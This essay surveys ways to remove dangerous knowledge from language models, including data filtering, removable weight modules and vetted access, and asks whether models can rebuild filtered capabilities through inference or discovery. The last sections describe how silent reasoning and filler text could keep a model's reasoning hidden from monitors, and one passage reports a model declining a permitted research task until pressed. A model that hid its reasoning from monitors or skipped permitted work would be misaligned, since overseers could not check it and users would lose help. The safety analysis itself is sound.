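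Broader filtering gave mixed results. Jerry Wei thought more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become far less useful to scientists. He was not sure the reduction in risk would justify that loss. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic had tried filtering out data that teaches this skill, and still did not consider the result safe enough. The company preferred to screen conversations with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei did not rule out filtering for subjects with few benign uses.

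Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, welcomed the account but thought other researchers needed more evidence before changing their minds. Anthropic had not published the results, so he couldn't tell whether it had used a simple list of banned words or a careful multi-stage filter, whether its tests resembled textbook questions or real tasks, or how much neighbouring knowledge the models had lost. He also asked whether the company had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Cost need not have prevented small experiments, since a participant in the discussion estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000.

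O'Brien asked what Anthropic had put in place of the removed text. He wrote that in his own project, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of the loss of benign knowledge. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million tokens of biology, and a filter removes 30 million of them, of which only 10 million concern the hazard. The developer can train a second time on 30 million of the remaining 70 million tokens, so the model still processes 100 million tokens of biology. Most of the information in the 20 million harmless tokens the filter removed probably appears elsewhere in the corpus, and the repetition helps the model learn it.

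Replacement text can't restore a fact that appeared only in the removed documents. It therefore works well for classifier errors in well-covered subjects but poorly for specialist knowledge that overlaps with the hazard. It may also strengthen the background knowledge that a capable model could use to work out what the filter removed. O'Brien gave no figures in his reply, but the Wikipedia experiment supports his view that the choice of replacement matters. In that experiment, the replacement text covered all the remaining subjects, and general knowledge improved while knowledge of the neighbouring subjects got worse.

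O'Brien also wrote that his team's filter had brought WMDP exam scores close to chance without noticeably harming performance in college-level biology. That holds only for the version of the exam with hidden answer options.

Neither account refutes the other, because they concern different models and different losses. O'Brien described models with about 7 billion parameters, intended for open-weight release, which he tested with exams. Jerry Wei described far more capable models that can search for information and that the company runs on its own servers. A college biology test can show that a model retains undergraduate knowledge, but a research biologist wants help with problems that textbooks don't cover, and that help is the most likely to draw on specialist knowledge closely related to the hazard.

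Anthropic's published experiment is also compatible with Jerry Wei's account, although participants in the discussion wondered what had changed since. One can fairly call the one-third reduction that Chen and colleagues achieved small, and it doesn't show how much science a developer would have to remove to eliminate the rest of the margin over guessing. Only a series of models trained with progressively broader filters, and tested on both research-level science and the hazard, could answer that question. Until someone publishes such a study, Wei's claim about broad filtering is informed testimony from a company with unusual experience, but outsiders can't check it.

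### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude Opus 4

Another participant in the discussion asserted that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related information from the training data of Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at its release in May 2025. The participant said the aim was to keep the model below the company's threshold for stricter safeguards. If true, this would be a rare case of a leading developer trying the method on a leading model and finding it insufficient.

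Anthropic's documents don't show whether it filtered weapons-related knowledge from the model's training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on openness, quotes the system card, the report that accompanied the model, as mentioning "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. Anthropic told the Stanford researchers that the purpose of each method was proprietary, so the classification could have been for weapons-related knowledge, spam or something else. Anthropic uses almost the same words about the much later Claude Sonnet 5.5.

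The threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says in the system card that it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold. Outside experts found the model more accurate than its predecessors on some relevant topics but still poor on others. A partial filter could produce this unevenness, but so could ordinary gaps in what a model has learned.

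Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) matches the company's safeguards against misuse to the criteria of its own standard. The listed safeguards include classifiers that screen conversations, monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and access controls, but not data filtering. So even if Anthropic did filter the training data, it did not rely on the filter when it argued that the model was safe to release.

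### Confining knowledge to weights that a developer can delete

*Beyond Data Filtering* proposes a way to avoid part of the trade-off. The researchers kept biology articles in the training data but trained the model so that its knowledge of biology ended up in a small set of weights, which they then deleted. They call the method Selective GradienT Masking, or SGTM. A transformer consists of repeated blocks, each with attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and hidden units, which process it further. In every block, the researchers reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology.

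Training then depended on the label of the text:

1. For an article labelled as biology, the whole model predicts the next token, and the training algorithm calculates how every weight should change. It then changes only the reserved weights.
2. For an article that is confidently labelled as something else, the algorithm switches the reserved weights off while the model makes its predictions. The other weights therefore learn to work without them.
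3. For an article with no confident label, the model trains in the ordinary way, and all its weights can change.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. In the Wikipedia experiment, they applied the second treatment to a random tenth of the non-biology articles and the third to the rest.

In practice, most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology text ends up in the reserved weights, even though nothing stops that text from changing the ordinary ones. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, they contribute most to predictions about it, so the algorithm makes most of its adjustments there when another biology article appears. Researchers call this absorption. Measurements on a model trained on English and Spanish stories were consistent with it. Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, even when the researchers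 stopped restricting which weights it could change.

They used the same stories to measure how much gets past this mechanism. They left 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. With data filtering, the model would have learned from all of it. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

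This is the method's main attraction for a developer with an imperfect classifier, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random, so these closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, and the reserved weights may be less likely to absorb text unlike what they have specialised in.

On Wikipedia, SGTM produced a compute penalty of 99 per cent for biology, slightly above both filters. For medicine, chemistry and earth science, the penalty was 38 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the narrow filter and 67 per cent for the strict one. SGTM therefore preserved much of the neighbouring knowledge that the strict filter discarded, but lost far more than the narrow filter did.

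The researchers put SGTM's compute penalty on general knowledge at 6 per cent in their main results and 5 per cent in a more detailed analysis. That is small beside the harm an unsafe model could do, but a developer choosing between methods should also compare SGTM with filtering. The narrow filter left more training time for general subjects, so the filtered model did as well on them as an unfiltered model trained with 10 per cent more compute. SGTM is about 14 per cent behind the filtered model. Either percentage is a lot of money for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run.

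### One module for each subject

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that a filter produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants one version with virology and another without has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of removable weights to several subjects at once, using a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

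GRAM adds a small group of hidden units, called a module, to each layer for every sensitive subject. The rest of the network is the core. If h is the input to such a layer, its output is

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. On a virology paper, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the result, and in the main experiment the core learned from it half the time. Freezing the core more often isolates the subject better but makes the model worse at it. On general text the core always learns, and one randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on, so that the core gets used to working with and without modules.

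Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, including ordinary scientific papers and code, and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, a single training run gives 16 configurations.

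The researchers measured each model by its compute ratio, which compares it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts a subject as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. The table averages over five configurations, one with no sensitive subject and four with one each. As a simpler alternative, the researchers used LoRA, an established form of fine-tuning. They trained a model on general text only and then added a small set of weights for each subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method.

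| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Subjects removed, after an attempt to restore them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately filtered models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM and LoRA both came close to matching five filtered models with only one training run, and LoRA is much easier to add to an existing training process. However, the attempt to restore the subjects used only about half a million tokens, compared with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data would recover part of what any of these methods removed.

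The ratio varies widely between removed subjects, which the averages don't show. For the configuration that keeps only virology, Roland and colleagues report ratios of 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Without the cybersecurity module, the model predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the ordinary model did after three quarters of its training. LoRA gave similar figures, so a fault in the modules is unlikely to explain these results. Lisp looks unlike other code, while a cybersecurity paper consists largely of academic English and general computer science, which the core learns from other documents.

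Because of the overlap problem, a developer would have to remove general computer science from the core to push the figure for cybersecurity much lower, and every programmer who uses the model would notice. The measure can't show how much of the 0.76 is useful for an attack and how much is just the ability to predict ordinary sentences.

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology each time. The average ratio for the three removed subjects fell from 0.70 at the smallest size to 0.42 at the largest, and it fell almost identically in separately filtered models. For general text, the ratio stayed above 0.89. Removal therefore became more effective at larger sizes, relative to an ordinary model of the same size, without a growing loss of general ability. But the researchers caution that in absolute terms the larger models were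 still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM brought the removed subjects down to 0.60, while filtering brought them down only to 0.85 because it treated all unlabelled text as harmless. GRAM lost part of that advantage after the same short attempt at restoration, which raised its figure to 0.76 and left the filtered model's at 0.85.

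All these results are about text prediction. Nobody has shown how GRAM models perform on real tasks, or whether the separation persists after the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

### A fuller model for vetted users

O'Brien suggested a division like this in his reply to Jerry Wei. More than 99 per cent of users would get a model trained on filtered data, and that model might cover biology up to the first year of a doctorate. The developer would train a copy further on the removed text and offer it only to people who register in advance, such as biologists.

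A version of this policy already exists without filtering. Anthropic exempts some organisations from some of its classifiers' actions after checking that they are legitimate, take basic security measures and have a record of following its rules. All users get a model that contains the knowledge, and the company decides who can access it. If the knowledge were kept in a separate model or module, jailbreaking the public version would expose much less of it.

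The fuller version also has to be good at the subject, and it isn't always. SGTM's Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before the reserved weights were deleted, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent, because so few weights had been allowed to learn it. A looser variant reduced this to 30 per cent, but deletion then raised its penalty to only 88 per cent, instead of 99. GRAM did better, with ratios close to 1 for the subjects it kept. Its ratio for general text was 0.90 with all four modules on, compared with 0.96 with virology alone, so a user cleared for everything may get a slightly weaker general model.

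With vetting, the loss falls mainly on legitimate users who aren't approved. Suppose 10 million people use a model, 50,000 of them need the specialist knowledge for legitimate work, and the developer approves 40,000. The approved users lose only the time it takes to apply, and most other users never notice the restriction. The 10,000 who go without the knowledge are likely to include students, independent researchers and scientists at institutions the developer has never heard of. Vetting also requires the developer to keep a model with all the modules in place, which could be stolen. And vetting can't control who uses a model with open weights. A developer can delete the modules before publishing a model, but if it publishes the full version for scientists to run themselves, everyone else can download it too.

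Each module also needs a list of what belongs in it. Roland and colleagues filled theirs by choosing collections of papers and code on each subject, which works for a virology paper but doesn't determine where an article on membrane transport should go. If the article counts as general text, the core learns it and every user has the prerequisite knowledge, but if it goes into a restricted module, the public model loses it. A developer can restrict more material when vetted specialists keep access to it, but only while the people who need it are few enough to vet. That might be true of dosing tables, but for membrane transport the developer would have to vet every biology student.

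## Can the capability be reached by a route nobody listed?

Filters and removable modules both depend on experts to list what to restrict, so neither blocks a route the experts overlooked. A model could take such a route by inferring a missing fact from scattered hints, substituting one component of a task for another, or working out the knowledge from scratch.

### Fragments that a filter leaves behind

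Before concluding that a model inferred something, a tester has to rule out that the model read it in its training data. OpenAI removed non-English web pages from GPT-2's training data, yet the model could still translate a little French. According to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), it scored 11.5 for French into English and 5 for English into French on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones. The best system of the time that learned without translated examples scored 33.5 into English. OpenAI then ran a language detector on the training data and found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than researchers usually used to train such systems.

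GPT-2 translated better from French into English than the other way because it already wrote English well and needed only enough French to guess each sentence's meaning. A skill the developer keeps can therefore make up for much of what the model lacks in a subject the developer filters out.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, looked for the same problem in six well-known English corpora and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. One corpus had already passed through a classifier meant to exclude such text. They also tested how well models could identify parts of speech in other languages. For the RoBERTa models, accuracy in a language rose with the amount of that language in the training data (a rank correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7) and depended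 much less on how closely the language resembled English. The link was weaker for two other model families, and nobody retrained the models on purely English text to check whether the leaked text was the cause. Still, some abilities that seem to come from inference probably come from leaked text, and a better classifier would reduce those.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A perfect classifier wouldn't stop a model from inferring a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between "City 50337" and well-known cities. Each distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one, and three such circles normally meet at a single point. Together, the statements reveal that City 50337 is Paris, though no single one does. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000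 kilometres away, and added noise so the model couldn't match the distances to memorised ones. The experiment covered five hidden cities, with 5,045 examples each.

The fine-tuned models then had to identify the cities without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. On average, the ten models named the right city 56 per cent of the time. They could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked which food is common in City 50337, with alternatives from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57 per cent.

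Treutlein and colleagues tried four other tasks.

| Each training example | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One toss of a named coin | How often the coin lands heads | The models' answers distinguished 70 from 80 per cent in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and 8 of 8 for GPT-4 |
| One input and output of a named function | The function's definition | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
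| Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions produced the data | GPT-3.5 did poorly, but better than the baseline |
| Whether the sum of several hidden bits is odd or even | The value of each bit | GPT-3.5 gave the right values an average probability of 80 per cent |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than after training on the full set. A developer who tests a batch of documents by pasting some of them into a prompt may therefore underestimate what a model would infer from training on the whole batch.

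These experiments made inference easier than it would be in pretraining. The models trained on thousands of clean hints about each hidden fact, whereas hints in an ordinary corpus are scattered among unrelated documents. The models had also already learned a great deal about Paris, so they only had to connect a new label to it. Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it in dangerous settings, which would require much more complex inferences.

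A model can most easily infer a filtered fact from scattered hints when the fact is a choice among things its training data still covers. Suppose a developer removes every statement that metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes. The model might still infer this by combining pharmacy sales figures, reports of side effects in newly diagnosed patients and a novel with a diabetic character. Inferring how metformin works from such hints would be much harder if every explanation were missing.

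Text that looks irrelevant to a subject can still shape what a model does. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and the model then behaved in general as if it were living in that century. A classifier for historical content would be unlikely to flag a list of bird names.

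### Joining facts that a model learned separately

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies the hidden-city result as induction, in which the model finds a pattern common to many observations. A task may instead require the model to connect two different facts, one leading to the other, and models have done surprisingly poorly at this.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned both facts and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

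The failure disappeared when both facts were in the same document or the same prompt. The models also often succeeded when one of the facts was real and learned in pretraining. For example, after training on the fact that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often identify the creator of Kevin's favourite language. A new hint is therefore more useful to a model if it connects to something the model learned in pretraining.

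*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in small models pretrained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models recalled single facts with about 97 per cent accuracy but answered only about 1 per cent of questions such as "When was Y's closest friend born?". Adding text that joined such facts raised accuracy to as much as 76 per cent on new questions about the people in that text. Accuracy on questions about everyone else stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in all nine formats the researchers used. The models seem to have learned about particular people rather than a general way of joining facts.

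*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a small eight-layer transformer. In the example of Russ and Hay, the lower layers identify Russ's spouse as Hay, and the upper layers must then look up where Hay was born. But if the network was trained on Hay's birthplace only as a separate fact, its lower layers do that lookup, and its upper layers learn only to turn the result into a word. Zhang and colleagues largely solved the problem by running the signal through the same layers twice, so that the second pass could use the facts the layers had learned for the first.

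That remedy may not carry over to ordinary pretraining. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a network that reused its layers still answered almost none of the questions whose linking item had never appeared in a training example that joined two facts. A further redesigned network answered them almost perfectly when trained only to predict answers, but its accuracy rose and then fell when it was trained to predict every token, as language models are.

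A model's size also affects how well it can combine facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could barely join two facts even when both were in the prompt. On a test of seven short sentences, where guessing would score 33 per cent, the best models scored about 50 per cent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

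Much stronger models can combine facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent. Gemini answered 34 per cent of three-step questions correctly, but no model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt could not directly switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so there is a small chance that some of its answers relied on hidden reasoning.

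O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered language models with 6.9 billion parameters. If a model of that size fails to reconstruct a removed fact, that is only weak evidence that a much larger model trained on the same data would fail too. These experiments also didn't let models reason in writing, as they normally do. When allowed to, even the models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment could usually join the facts.

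### Replacing one component with another

Suppose a developer wants a model that can't explain how to bake a cake, and removes everything about eggs from the training data. Most cake recipes use eggs to hold the mixture together. A model that has learned what the eggs are for could look for a substitute, and mashed banana would work, though the cake may be worse.

Experts who list prerequisites tend to think of the components people normally use. Someone who lacks one of them may accept a substitute that is slower, more expensive or less reliable, and that no specialist would choose. A classifier will have trouble finding such substitutes because documents usually discuss their ordinary uses. For example, mashed banana can replace eggs in a cake, but most pages about it discuss it as a breakfast food.

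The number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of substitutes. If a task has five roles to fill and three components can fill each of them, there are

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

possible combinations. Some of them won't work, since changing one component may require changing another. But the developer doesn't have to list all 243. As in the hitting-set example with Catalan, it is enough to remove something from every route, and removing all three components for any one role does that.

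The experts may know only two of the three components, which would leave 3⁴, or 81, combinations open, all using the one they missed. A developer should therefore prefer a role for which the experts are confident that they know every option, even if a component for another role looks more dangerous. Experts can be more confident about a role with strict physical requirements than about one that many everyday materials could fill.

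Finding a substitute for a component requires knowing why it is there. Textbooks often explain this, and a filter that removes only instructions leaves those textbooks in the training data.

### Three physicists without the secrets

Every capability on an expert's list was once worked out by people who had no instructions for it. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, a United States weapons laboratory, began testing whether newcomers could repeat one such achievement by asking a few young physicists to design a credible nuclear weapon using only public information. It called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which countries would be next to acquire nuclear weapons.

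The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American records, has collected the surviving documents. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently completed their doctorates, started the project. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. None of the three had a background in weapons or access to secret designs, but they could use public literature and the laboratory's computers. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that its members couldn't reveal by a surprised look that they were on the right track. Even so, their report discusses possible leaks of secret information that they had come across in the laboratory and in published work.

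The work took about three years, though the laboratory had planned for one. Dobson and Selden produced a design on paper that they considered credible without a test. A State Department announcement described it as workable, and James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told officials that the experiment had succeeded.

However, two reviewers, whose critique is part of the official report, found that more detailed calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures, and they judged the physicists' confidence in the result unwarranted. Censors have removed most of the evidence on both sides. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) treats the experiment's success as undetermined. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Alex Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks it misleading to cite the experiment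 as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. He also stresses that a design on paper is far from being a weapon. The National Security Archive still considers access to the nuclear material the biggest barrier.

Even on the sceptical reading, three physicists new to the field used a public library to produce a design detailed enough that specialists had to run their own calculations to criticise it. Official secrecy had worked like a filter that removes instructions but leaves foundational knowledge. The three had access to a large scientific literature published since 1945. They also knew that such a weapon was possible, which the scientists who built the first one had not known when they started. A developer could hardly keep a model from learning that it was possible without removing much of twentieth-century history from the training data.

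The experiment can't show what would have happened if the physicists had lacked the foundations too. Its result also depended on their talent. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory was selective and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Similarly, a stronger model may be able to reach a hazardous capability from foundations that are safe to leave in a weaker model's training data.

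The physicists also chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it more interesting. The reviewers objected that a government might care more about quick results. Conversely, experts who list only the routes a practical attacker would take could overlook one that someone takes out of curiosity or because it suits their training.

### An attack that no document contained

Dobson and Selden were trying to repeat something that others had already achieved, but a model can also discover something that nobody knows. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or website is authentic). HAWK was a candidate for a United States standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview,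 working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

The attack reduces the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest key size from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but they would have to be twice as long to give the intended security. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack before publishing it.

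Nobody had written this attack down, so filtering the training data could only have removed the research that the attack builds on. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of mathematical symmetry would make an attack possible, but had left open whether anyone could find one in HAWK. The model reviewed this literature as it worked, so filtering the training data alone would not have denied it access. Cryptographers also need this literature to design secure systems and to find flaws in them before criminals do.

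The researcher was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave organisational advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

In a second project, Anthropic asked the model to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model didn't try, because it judged an improvement impossible. After a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A tester who accepted the first answer would have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

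### When an answer needs a laboratory

Cryptography may be a special case, because a computer can check the answer. Claude wrote a program that carried out its attack on HAWK, so both Claude and the researcher could confirm that it worked. A new laboratory procedure has no such check, so someone has to obtain the materials, carry it out and, if it fails, find out why.

Wellerstein notes that American and Soviet weapons designers owed their confidence to thousands of test explosions, which nobody can fully replace by calculating from first principles. Suppose a model proposes 20 ways to carry out a laboratory step, and only one works. A program that could check them might find the right one overnight. If each test takes two weeks in a laboratory, someone trying them in random order would need 10.5 attempts on average, or about 21 weeks. A novice might also discard the right method after carrying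 it out badly.

But a model that reasons better can reduce the number of experiments. If it narrows the 20 possibilities to 4, the average wait falls to five weeks. The size of the reduction depends on how well existing theory and data predict the result, which varies greatly between subjects.

Some mathematical results are hard to check. The attack on weakened AES would take far too much computing to run in full, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Some dangerous capabilities also require no laboratory. A person looking for a software flaw can often test an idea within seconds, so the reply is much less reassuring about cyberattacks than about biology or chemistry.

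### Estimating how many routes are missing

Developers can't count the routes that nobody has thought of, but they can estimate the number from how much independent lists overlap, just as they can for single prerequisites. Suppose two teams each list routes to the same capability. The first lists 12 and the second lists 10, and 6 routes are on both lists. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of

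12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have listed 12 + 10 − 6, or 16, different routes, so about four are missing.

With such small numbers, one route more or less in common changes the result considerably.

| Routes on both lists | Estimated total | Different routes listed | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 7 | about 17 | 15 | about 2 |

The teams also have to agree on what counts as one route. If they describe the same route in different words and fail to notice, the overlap looks too small and the estimate comes out too high.

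The error is more serious when the teams think alike. Suppose there are really 40 routes, but 20 of them use ideas from a field in which neither team has any training. Each team finds about half of the other 20, so the lists overlap just as before and the estimate is again 20. The estimate covers only routes that people with the teams' training could have thought of, so it implies that four routes are missing from the lists when 24 are.

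A third team with a different background can reveal this. Suppose it lists 8 routes. If the first two teams really had found 16 of 20 routes, about 6 of the 8 should already be on their combined list. If only 3 are, the same formula gives an estimated total of 16 × 8 / 3, or about 43 routes. A developer trying this on a harmless stand-in, such as treating diabetes, might ask doctors, then pharmacists, then vets.

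A capable model could serve as one of the teams, since Claude found a weakness in HAWK that human reviewers had missed. It would approach the problem differently, though it was trained on many of the same books the other teams have read. For a real hazard, however, the developer would be asking a model for new routes to a weapon and would have to guard the answers closely. No estimate of this kind covers discoveries that depend on future research, and the count doesn't show how difficult the missing routes are.

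### What a longer route costs

The defender's case is that the remaining routes are harder. Experts probably think of the shortest and most reliable routes first, so the ones they miss will often be longer. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, a route with three steps works 73 per cent of the time, but one with ten steps works only 35 per cent. Checking each step can improve these odds, but it takes time and skill.

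Maiwald and colleagues restored the viral knowledge missing from their largest protein model for less than $80 of computing, while the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but an attacker will normally take the cheapest route available. Rediscovery therefore becomes important only when the developer has blocked the cheaper routes, but its cost is likely to fall as models improve.

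A longer route also gives a company that runs its own model more chances to notice misuse. If a safety classifier had a 5 per cent chance of recognising each suspicious exchange, independently of the others, it would catch someone who needs three exchanges 14 per cent of the time and someone who needs forty 87 per cent of the time. The real advantage is smaller, because classifiers tend to repeat their mistakes and an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts.

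The experiments on joining facts partly support the defender, because models that can't combine new facts silently have to write out the steps, and a monitor can read them. But models have improved at silent reasoning. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of Greenblatt's two-step questions, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 per cent without filler text and 60 per cent when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, so a monitor couldn't use them to detect the reasoning they make possible. Balesni and colleagues therefore recommend testing monitors directly, by having models attempt whole tasks while another model tries to catch misbehaviour.

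Inference during training is even harder to observe. The models that identified City 50337 had already inferred the answer during training, so they could name the city without writing any reasoning. A monitor would see only an ordinary question and a short reply.

A company could easily notice that someone is using a model to produce a very large amount of text, but it might struggle to tell whether the work is dangerous. Claude produced about a billion tokens while developing and refining the attack on weakened AES, and Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the result and write it up. If the model's weights are public, the company can't see the work at all.
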